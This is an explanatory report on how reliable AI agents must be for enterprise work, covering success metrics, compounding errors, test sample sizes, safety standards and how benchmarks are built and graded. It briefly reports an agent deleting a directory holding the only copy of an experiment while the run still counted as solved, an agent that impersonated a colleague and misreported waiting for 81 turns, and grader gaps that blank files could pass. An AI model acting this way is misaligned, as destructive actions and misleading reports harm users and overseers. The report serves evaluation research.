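# When AI systems will be reliable enough for professional work in enterprises

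## What reliability means when an AI agent does professional work

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as files, databases and command lines. Companies want agents to do professional work such as processing refunds, updating insurance claims, drafting contracts and repairing servers. An agent saves little labour if a person has to check everything it produces, so much of its value depends on how much of that checking a company can stop. When agents will be reliable enough depends on the tasks, the success rate the company requires and how much human checking remains.

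A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around it that gives it tools, runs its actions and controls when it stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the developer of the Claude models, treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the software company SAP, compares testing a model alone to inspecting an engine, and testing an agent to driving the whole car under various conditions.

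Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading. Many graders check what the agent changed instead of relying on its closing message. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader looks for the reservation in the airline's database. But a pass covers only what the grader checks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The run still counted as solved, even though that directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

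*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that many papers report only the average success rate on a first attempt, often from a single run. That may be enough for somebody who wants help with one spreadsheet and will check the result anyway. But a company that puts 10,000 refunds a month through an agent with a 90% success rate gets about 1,000 wrong refunds a month. It also needs to know whether the same request gets different results on different days, whether an odd date format or a slow database causes failures, whether anyone can identify the bad cases beforehand, and how much damage the worst of them do.

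Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely a system does its task, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took these four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into twelve metrics. An agent can be very capable but unreliable in this sense, or modestly capable but highly reliable within its limits. Severity needs its own measure, because an agent that misformats one invoice in fifty has the same failure probability as one that pays the wrong supplier once in fifty. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats failure probability, the rate of particular events and expected severity as distinct targets.

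### Three ways of counting success

The commonest measures count only successes and failures. Suppose that an agent solves a given task with probability p on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. Then for that task:

- pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is p
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is p^k

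A benchmark's score is the chosen measure averaged over its tasks. When k = 1, all three measures are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Pass@k came from research on code generation, where a model can write several solutions and automatic tests can pick out one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, which requires every one of k attempts to succeed, because customer service has no such filter and the agent has to get each customer's request right the first time. In the benchmark, an agent deals with simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written company policy, and the grader compares the final state of the database with the correct one. GPT-4o, then among the leading models, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance on every task,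 it would have solved only about 2% of them eight times in a row, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

Nobody can observe p directly, so testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The unbiased estimate of pass^k that Yao and colleagues give is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). If an agent succeeded in 18 of 20 runs of a task, the formula puts its pass^5 at 55%, while raising 18/20 to the fifth power gives 59%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this simpler calculation is too high on average, because a lucky count raises the result more than an equally unlucky count lowers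 it. They also warn against applying either measure to a benchmark's overall average. Testers have to compute it for each task and then take the mean.

### Two agents that both average 90%

Two hypothetical agents illustrate why the calculation is done in that order. One is erratic and succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while the other is predictable, always solving the same nine tasks in ten and always failing the tenth.

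| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 90% | over 99.9999% | 43% |
| Predictable agent | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The two agents would tie on a leaderboard of average scores. Computing pass^8 from the average alone would give 43% for both, which is far too low for the predictable agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. Given enough runs, the inconsistent class would contain all of the erratic agent's tasks and none of the predictable agent's.

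If two agents each fail about 1,000 of 10,000 jobs, a company might well prefer the one whose failures are predictable. After some testing, the company can learn which kind of job that agent cannot do and give those jobs to its staff. The other 9,000 jobs need no checking. The erratic agent's failures are scattered across all 10,000 jobs, so the company must check every job or accept the errors. Rabanser and colleagues find the same preference in safety engineering and state it more strongly, saying that a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

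The predictable agent is preferable only if somebody can recognise the tenth of jobs it always fails before the work begins. If those jobs look like all the others, the advantage disappears, as an older definition of reliability shows. Software engineers define reliability as the probability of no failure over the next n tasks, given the mix of tasks that the user actually has, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this definition to language models. If the next eight jobs arrive at random from the company's mix, the predictable agent's chance of completing all eight is 0.9^8, or 43%, the same as the erratic agent's. Its pass^8 score is 90% only because pass^8 measures eight attempts at the same task.

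Retries can also make the erratic agent the better choice. Where a trustworthy test is easy to run and a failed attempt does no harm, as with much programming, the erratic agent can try again until it succeeds, while the predictable agent will never solve its tenth task. Anthropic similarly recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the right result every time. Most refunds and payments call for pass^k, since a wrong one has already gone out before anyone thinks to retry.

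Real models differ in a similar way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 507 business workflows 20 times each, including hotel bookings, car insurance claims and IT help desk requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 66.50% on pass@1 and Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 57.37%, a gap of nine percentage points. On pass^20 they scored 47.53% and 17.60%, a gap of thirty points. About 71% of Claude Opus 5's successes therefore came from workflows it completed every time, compared with less than a third of Kimi-K3's. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast among 19 models on jobs that an agent does by sending requests to other programs. The models' scores were within seven percentage points of one another on pass@5 but spread across 44 points on pass^5.

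### How errors compound over steps

Professional tasks take many steps, so small error rates compound. If a task needs N steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p^N. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a slightly less than even chance of completing a 69-step task and a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. To complete 99% of its 100-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.99% of steps right. Engineers count such rates in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Under this model, per-step reliability must be about two nines higher than the target for a whole 100-step task, and about three nines higher for a 1,000-step task.

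| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents this calculation only as a baseline, although people often cite the calculation as proof that agents can't complete long tasks. It assumes that one wrong step ruins the task and that every step has the same risk of error, independent of the other steps. Neither assumption holds for agents.

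Recovery makes the largest difference. An agent can read an error message, rerun a test and repair its own mistake. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost for good. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing beyond repair. If the agent never recovers, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about six in ten survive at the same error rate. The parameters are invented, but the model shows why catching mistakes can matter as much over a long task as avoiding them.

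Agents have been poor at catching their own mistakes. Rahman and colleagues had annotators mark the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. They defined a mistake as a decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. After that first mistake, the agent still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the error. A wrong step also made the next step roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. The environment mattered more than the harness. Software-engineering agents often missed their mistakes but recovered anyway because the environment gave them rich feedback, while computer-use agents tended to notice that something was wrong but stay stuck.

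One error can make a whole task fail, as in a run that Wang and colleagues describe. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, without making any new mistakes. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

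Linked errors can make long tasks more likely to succeed than the simple formula predicts. When mistakes cluster, the same number of them falls in fewer runs, so more runs finish without any. Wan and colleagues could measure this because their benchmark contains both single subtasks and chains of up to 20 subtasks from the same simulated systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks on average. If errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from grading, because a chain's grade depends only on its last subtask and the earlier ones that later work relies on. Clustering probably explains another part, since a model that copes with the early subtasks in a given system tends to cope with the later ones too.

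An average success rate per step can also lead to an overestimate of reliability when failures are concentrated in a few steps. If a task has 98 steps that never fail and two that each fail half the time, the average step succeeds 99% of the time. The formula then predicts a 37% success rate for the whole task, but the true figure is 25%. *LEAD* (2026) reports this kind of pattern in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, where OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most steps but failed more than half the time on a few hard ones. A company therefore has to run a long job many times from start to finish to learn an agent's success rate on it, because it cannot work that out from the agent's success rate on small pieces. This is also why researchers track time horizons, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate.

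### How many runs a claim needs

An agent that completes 20 jobs out of 20 could still have a true success rate well below 100%. An agent that succeeds 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing all 20, so a perfect record over 20 jobs is enough to conclude only that the success rate is at least 86%, at the usual 95% confidence. The same limit applies to each Claude Opus 5 workflow that succeeded in 20 out of 20 runs, judged on its own record alone.

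If an agent's true success rate is s, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is s^n. To claim a success rate above s with 95% confidence, testers need enough runs without a failure to bring s^n below 5%. That takes 299 runs for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%, figures that also appear in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after n runs without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. Each additional nine therefore requires about ten times as many runs. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested a system that turns plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models and corrects them until they pass a checker. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases, which supports a success rate of 99.5% but is far too little evidence for a failure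 rate of one in a billion. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the number of failure-free runs needed for that rate at three billion.

All these figures assume that no run fails. If one does, supporting a claim of 99% reliability takes 473 runs instead of 299. An unreliable system can also pass a small test. A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on a 313-item test.

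The runs must also cover enough different tasks. If a company tests the predictable agent on ten of its tasks, 30 times each, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten is the kind the agent always fails. The company would then see 300 successes in 300 runs and conclude that the agent is at least 99% reliable, when its true reliability on the company's work is 90%. Testing the agent once on each of 300 different tasks, picked at random, would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

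Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for the variance of an agent's average score. With M tasks and N runs of each, it is (T + W/N) / M, where T is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and W is the average variance of a single run within a task. Adding runs reduces only the W/N term, while adding tasks reduces the whole variance. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5. Adding runs also can't make up for a set of tasks that differs from the company's own work.

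The count of successful runs also applies only to the agent that was tested. A new model or a change to the harness may alter every success rate, in which case the old runs are little evidence of how reliable the new system is. Comparing very reliable systems takes even more runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used a million evaluations per setting to distinguish failure rates of about 0.03% and 0.06% on simple mathematics problems, which a model can answer in seconds. If a professional task takes an agent an hour, the 2,995 runs without a failure needed to support a claim of 99.9% reliability would take about four months of continuous running, not counting the time to grade the work.

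## Standards that could count as reliable enough

A company that has tested an agent enough to know how often it succeeds still has to decide whether that is often enough. There is no agreed threshold for professional work. People who disagree about whether agents are ready are often applying different standards, and the same agent can meet one and fail another.

### Six rival standards

The simplest standard is a fixed score on a named benchmark, such as 90% on a set of office tasks. It is useful for vendor comparisons and for forecasts tied to a date, because anyone can check whether a system has reached the score. A company can also use it to shortlist products. But reaching the score is a weak reason to let an agent work alone, since the company's own tasks may differ from the benchmark's and an agent that averages 90% may still be erratic.

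A stricter standard is success on all of k attempts, which Yao and colleagues measure with pass^k. Snorkel (2026) publishes pass^3 as the measure of reliability and pass@3 as the measure of coverage for its benchmark of advanced software engineering. An agent that meets the pass^k standard can do the tested kinds of job without anyone choosing among several outputs. Since pass^k falls as k grows, a vendor that claims to meet the standard has to state k.

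Other standards compare agents with people. A benchmark with a human baseline, such as DBA-Bench for database repair, can show whether an agent matches qualified staff on the same tasks. If it does, a company could put the agent in a worker's place and keep its existing checks, as long as those checks also catch the kinds of mistakes agents make. The research group Epoch AI instead grades models' work against what it expects of its own employees. A manager could delegate to an agent that met this standard much as they would to a contractor, although another manager might set a different standard.

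A cap on severe errors is a standard that comes from safety engineering. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate hard constraint and leave it out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Under such a cap, a company could leave an agent unattended even if the agent made many small mistakes.

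The last standard is lower total cost, counting checking, rework and undetected errors. It would let a company use an agent that fails often, provided that its failures cost little to find and fix. Checking can easily become the bottleneck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a company's capacity for review doesn't grow just because its agents produce more code. But reducing review can lead to more errors. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) used a log of purchase orders to study how uncertain a step should be before an agent hands it to a person. When the agent was allowed to handle more uncertain steps itself, it needed fewer human interventions per case, but it also decided more of the ambiguous steps, where it was less accurate.

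### Failure limits from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues cite two much stricter figures, a failure probability below 10^-5 for systems at safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4) and a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours in aviation. Both need some explanation before anyone applies them to office work.

SIL 4 is the highest of four levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a plant in an emergency. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) reproduces the standard's table, which has separate limits for systems that act rarely and systems that act often. To reach SIL 4, a system that has to act less than once a year must fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. The lower end of that band is one in 100,000 (10^-5). A system in frequent or continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million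 hours. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, though railway signalling relies on it.

An agent that processes 10,000 refunds a month is in frequent use, so the hourly limit would apply, allowing less than one wrong refund in about 11,000 years. Even the limit for rarely used systems would allow less than one wrong refund a month on average, and testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to support a claim that the agent meets it. Both limits are too strict for mistakes that a company can usually correct with an apology and a second payment. The lowest level, SIL 1, is closer to office work because it allows a rarely used system to fail on almost one demand in ten.

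The aviation figure applies to each way an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically, not to the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for roughly four accidents per 10 million flight hours, so regulators aimed for fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and divided the target among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets looser limits for milder failures in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on aircraft systems.

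| Severity | Example of the effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

This grading suits office work much better than the billion-hour figure. A company might accept one misformatted invoice in 50 but only one payment to the wrong supplier in 10,000. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely, and it counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. By the same logic, a company shouldn't let an agent delete its customer records without a second safeguard. A model judge that shares the agent's underlying model might not qualify,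 since both could make the same mistake.

### Enterprise-Bench and the database precedent

DevRev sells an AI agent called Computer to businesses. In July 2026 it released Enterprise-Bench, a public benchmark that it hopes will become a common standard. DevRev's *New Open Benchmark Creates Global Standard for Evaluating Enterprise AI* (2026) compares it to the tests of the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which gave database buyers a shared measure of speed in the 1990s. The benchmark has four levels:

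- L1, reactive: finding facts that have a definite answer, even if they are spread across several systems
- L2, analytical: reasoning in several steps, applying business rules and using judgement
- L3, strategic: coordinating work across departments and spotting problems unprompted
- L4, autonomous: planning and working unsupervised for long periods

The first release covers only L1 and L2. Agents answer 14 questions about a simulated payments company with 32,768 support tickets, 8,448 engineering issues and 8,704 sales opportunities, according to DevRev's *Enterprise Agent Benchmark* (2026). One task is to find every urgent ticket that has passed the response deadline in the customer's contract. Only about 0.16% of the data is relevant to any one task. Each agent attempts every task ten times, and an AI model grades each answer as pass or fail.

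On the largest dataset, Computer scored 94.3% and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 63.6%, although both used Claude Opus 4.8. DevRev has not set a pass mark. The result is good evidence that the software around a model can matter a great deal, but much weaker evidence that Computer is ready to work alone, because none of the tasks requires an agent to change a record or make a payment. The average also doesn't show how consistent Computer is. It failed eight of 140 attempts. Its pass^10, the share of tasks it completed on all ten attempts, would be 93% if all eight failures were on one task, but 43% if they were on eight different tasks.

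The history of the TPC suggests that a good public test also needs enforced rules. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) recounts how database vendors took an earlier public test called DebitCredit and dropped the requirements that hurt their scores. Eight companies founded the TPC in 1988 to stop this. The TPC made vendors publish their test data and the cost of the whole system. In 1993 a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database solely to raise the test score, which Oracle denied. The TPC then banned such features and required certified auditors to approve every result before publication.

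Enterprise-Bench matches the TPC on openness, since DevRev has published the data, the grading criteria and records of its own runs. It is much less independent. DevRev developed it with the non-profit Laude Institute, whose software ran the tests, but the professor who validated it sits on DevRev's board. Compare the Cloud's *DevRev opens its enterprise AI benchmark to the industry* (2026) calls DevRev's place at the top of its own leaderboard an obvious conflict of interest. The TPC's first test also set a minimum standard, requiring 90% of transactions to finish within two seconds. An equivalent for agents might compare costs only among systems that reach a stated success rate.

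### Reliability profiles for financial services

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying each use of an agent separately instead of ranking products. It is a working draft from September 2026 involving MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. US banking regulators had left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk in April 2026, so banks had no shared way to describe what their agents could safely do.

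A profile covers one agent as one institution has set it up, including its model, harness, tools and permissions. The institution states that the agent works reliably at a given level of autonomy, in a given line of business, for a list of permitted actions and under named controls. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo, from reading data to moving money and creating other agents. They define five tiers of autonomy:

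| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, while a person does the work | Nobody needs to |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Does a task in several steps, with a person approving each important action | The person |
| T3 | Does the whole task and asks for help when uncertain | A person, after a handover |
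| T4 | Works without approval inside limits that software enforces | The system itself, by moving to a tested safe state |

Each profile has floors, which are minimum results that an agent must achieve whatever its average score. In one worked example, a T2 agent investigates possible money laundering and recommends what to do. It fails if it tries to close a case, file a report with the authorities or contact a customer, or if it invents a fact in its write-up. The agent's profile expires after a month, or sooner if there is an important change to the model, tools or controls.

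The profile has to state whether the evidence comes from the bank's own documents, its own tests or tests by an independent assessor. This would make claims about reliability much easier to compare. But Hsu and colleagues don't give a numerical success rate for any tier. For example, they require the anti-money-laundering agent to recognise cases outside its remit at a rate above a "mandatory threshold", but don't propose a figure. Two banks could therefore issue similar profiles for agents with quite different error rates.

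### Why the standard should rise with autonomy

The same agent can be good enough with a reviewer and too unreliable without one. Suppose a clerk processes an insurance claim for $20, including the cost of the clerk's own mistakes. An agent does it for $1 and gets 90% of claims right. A reviewer costs $4 per claim and catches 90% of the agent's mistakes, and each claim sent back costs $20 to redo. Each uncaught mistake costs $300.

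With the reviewer, the average claim costs $9.80: $1 for the agent, $4 for the review, $1.80 for rework and $3 for missed mistakes. Without the reviewer, it costs $31, which is more than the clerk. On these figures, the agent is cheaper than the clerk if it gets more than about 69% of claims right with review, or about 94% without review. Removing the reviewer saves money only if the agent gets more than about 98.4% of claims right. If a missed mistake cost $3,000, that threshold would rise to about 99.85%.

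These figures hold only if reviewers actually check the agent's proposals. Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and inserting harmless but wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice. If reviewers approve proposals without checking them, a T2 agent counts as T3. *READY or Not* (2026) compared 496 policies for dividing cases between an agent and human reviewers. When human review was assumed to succeed 80% of the time, no policy that let the agent finish any cases alone was more than 77.5% reliable. Another 311 policies qualified only because they sent every case to a person.

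An agent's risk depends on what it does as well as how closely people supervise it. Considering only the actions involved, Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous agent that only reads data as less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. Companies can raise an agent's autonomy in stages. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a common sequence in which the agent first only proposes actions, then acts with human approval at important points, and finally works alone within fixed permissions. A success rate that justifies the first stage is little evidence that the agent is ready for the last.

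### What a question about timing must specify

A question about when agents will be reliable enough therefore has to name the set of tasks, the success rate, the number of repetitions, the human help allowed, the cost and the grader. For refunds, a complete question might read:

> By 31 December 2027, will any agent on general sale meet this standard at a named online retailer? Testers draw 1,000 refund requests at random from the previous quarter, and the agent attempts each one three times in a copy of the retailer's systems. In each round it may hand up to 5% of requests to staff, and nobody checks or corrects the rest. Of the requests it never hands over, at least 99% must end correctly all three times, and no attempt may send money to the wrong person. The total cost, including staff time and fixing mistakes, must be less than half what the retailer pays now. Two experienced refund supervisors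 with no ties to the vendor grade every outcome against the retailer's written policy, and a third settles disagreements.

The 5% limit prevents an agent from passing by handing every request to staff. Meeting the 99% pass mark doesn't prove that the agent is 99% reliable. To claim that level of reliability with 95% confidence, the retailer would need to see no more than three failures in 900 requests.

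## How benchmarks of professional tasks are built and graded

A company that can't run a test like that one has to rely on published benchmarks, whose scores depend on which tasks the designers chose and how they graded the work. Building a benchmark of professional work usually takes seven steps:

1. Choose the occupations or business areas to cover.
2. Recruit people who do that work and have them write tasks based on it.
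3. Supply the files, data and tools that the agent will need.
4. Write the grading, which may be a check on a database, a rubric (a list of experts' criteria) or instructions for people who will compare finished pieces of work.
5. Collect a human baseline from qualified people.
6. Have other people look for faulty tasks.
7. Keep some tasks private, so that developers can't train models on them.

In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, a model produces documents for experts to judge, while in EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, an agent changes the records of a simulated company.

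### GDPval: experts compare finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it selects the occupations with the highest total wages, excluding any in which less than 60% of the work is digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a combined total of about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI then recruited experts with an average of 14 years' experience, accepting fewer than one applicant in ten.

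Each task consists of a request, any files that go with it and the expert's own finished work, which serves as the human baseline. One task is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. At least three people reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

Experts from the same occupation graded the results by reading the request and ranking two or more pieces of work, without knowing which came from a model. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with work by human experts. Newer models have passed 50%, and the best has won or tied about 74%.

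These percentages are results of comparisons, not success rates. A model can lose a comparison with work that a company could still use, or win with work that contains a mistake. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing work, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic".

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a company would save if experts checked the model's work. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the experts. But an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review the result, and had to do the task from scratch if it wasn't good enough. Including the time for reviewing and redoing work, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as leaving the work to the expert.

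GDPval is easier than much office work because its prompts contain all the necessary context. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. The benchmark also excludes tasks that require proprietary software, personal data or conversations with other people.

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reruns the public tasks with AI models as judges. It compares models in pairs and converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, against 1600 for the DeepSeek model that anchors the scale. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with that model. The ratings don't show how either model would fare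 against a human expert. An earlier version of the scale put expert work at about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, but Artificial Analysis has since re-anchored the scale, so that figure can't be compared with the current ratings.

Newer models don't always score higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on these tasks. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol.

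### EnterpriseOps-Gym: database checks on a simulated company

*ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 164 database tables and 512 software tools. Its 1,150 tasks cover customer service, human resources, IT support, email, calendars, team workspaces, file storage and jobs that combine several of these. More than 160 people helped build the benchmark, including specialists in the more technical areas.

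For each task, the authors wrote a request and the policies that apply to it, then completed the task by hand to prove it was possible. They also wrote database queries to check whether an agent had reached the right result without breaking a policy or changing anything else. The average task took the authors nine steps and has about five conditions to satisfy, though one task has 44. The authors' solutions don't show how often another qualified person would succeed without help, so they are not a full human baseline.

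In one task, the agent has to attach a help article to a customer's case and email the customer a solution. Company policy says that an article found through an automated search must be labelled "suggested". The agent did much of the work, including finding the right article, but it failed the task because it labelled the article "resolution" and didn't email the customer. The customer's address was missing from the case, but the agent could have found it by looking up the contact and then the user account.

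When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, completing 37.4% of tasks. The best score was 51.9% on email and 28.5% on IT support. The benchmark also includes 30 tasks that are impossible, for example because a tool is missing or a policy forbids the request. The best model declined 53.9% of these without leaving unwanted changes behind.

The researchers gave agents only the tools relevant to each task, an advantage they might not have in a real company. This seems to have mattered little, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did just as well with up to 15 irrelevant tools added. Planning mattered much more, as the same model's score on customer service rose from 16.7% to 55.7% when it had a plan written by a human expert. Some of that gain probably came from hints in the plans, such as where to find a missing address.

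Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) reports a July 2026 rerun of 1,117 of the tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 51%. The rerun used a different harness, so the rise from 37.4% can't all be attributed to better models. By 2 December, Artificial Analysis had tested GPT-6.2 Astra on at least its low and medium effort settings, but the top score in its *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* was still 51.1%. The remaining tasks may be very hard, or some of them may be faulty, and only an audit could determine which.

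### What each way of grading misses

Database checks are quick and give the same result every time, but they cover only what their designers thought to check. Artificial Analysis describes a task in which an agent preparing for an audit must create a folder of four documents, including financial records showing revenue of $47.2 million, share the folder with two auditors, mark two IT incidents as resolved and delete an old budget report. Five checks confirm that the incidents are resolved, the folder exists, it contains exactly four files and the auditors can view it. None tests what the documents say or whether the old report was deleted. An agent could therefore pass even if all four files were blank and the old report was still there.

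This kind of grading also counts only actions that change records. A pointless search doesn't affect the grade, even if it wastes a customer's time. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied runs of τ-bench, the customer service benchmark that Yao and colleagues built. They found that each additional wrong action that changed the database cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks.

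Rubrics can cover the content of a document. Harvey, a legal AI company, has a benchmark of 120 private tasks with 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria each. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version in which three AI models each judge whether the work meets each criterion. But a legal memo can meet every criterion and still cite a contract clause that doesn't exist. Harvey found that experts choosing between two otherwise thorough answers often based their choice on such inventions. Artificial Analysis therefore added a separate check against the case documents and gives no credit for work that contains a serious invention. The check doesn't cover legal correctness, so a memo that misstates a law could still pass it.

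Model judges may also favour work from their own model family. OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval from GPT-5, and it agreed with human experts less often when grading work from capable OpenAI models. Using judges from several developers should reduce this problem. Artificial Analysis found minimal bias of this kind in its panel for the legal tasks.

Expert comparison can pick up qualities that are hard to write into a rubric, such as whether a presentation is clear enough to show a client, but experts often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined the agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between them. On the public tasks, experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time and with the automated grader about 66% of the time. Choosing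 winners at random would produce 50% agreement, so the experts' agreement with one another was about 21 percentage points above chance, and the grader's agreement with experts was about 16 points above.

Blinding was also imperfect, since some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally named itself. When other experts re-rated the work that had lost for GPT-5, about 23% of their ratings favoured it over the human's. Some of this disagreement must be a matter of taste. With nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, the averages can still rank models usefully, but they can't show that a model fails only 1% of the time, because experts disagree so often about which work is better.

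### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

The same work can score very differently depending on whether a benchmark counts individual checks or whole tasks. In the July rerun of EnterpriseOps-Gym, Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of individual checks but passed every check in only 51% of tasks. If failed checks were spread at random, it would pass only about 31% of tasks with five checks, so its failures must have clustered in particular tasks.

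Malay and colleagues argue against relying on the share of checks passed, because an agent can pass the checks on easy preparatory steps and fail the one that matters. Their argument is strong for agents that work unattended. For example, an agent that calculates a refund correctly but sends it to the wrong customer has still failed the task.

The case for requiring every criterion to be met is weaker when a person will edit the result anyway. The typical legal task in Harvey's benchmark has 55 criteria. An agent with an independent 99% chance of meeting each one would meet all 55 on only 58% of such tasks, but would miss at most one on 89%. A lawyer might fix a single omission in minutes. Artificial Analysis therefore reports how often a model misses no more than one or two criteria, as well as how often it meets them all.

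AutomationBench, a test of office software workflows from the company Zapier, combines the two approaches. In Artificial Analysis' version, an agent scores zero if it breaks a guardrail, a condition that was true at the start and had to stay true. Otherwise it gets credit for the share of objectives it completed. This is close to a cap on severe errors, because breaking a single guardrail cancels all credit for completed objectives.

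### How faulty tasks distort scores

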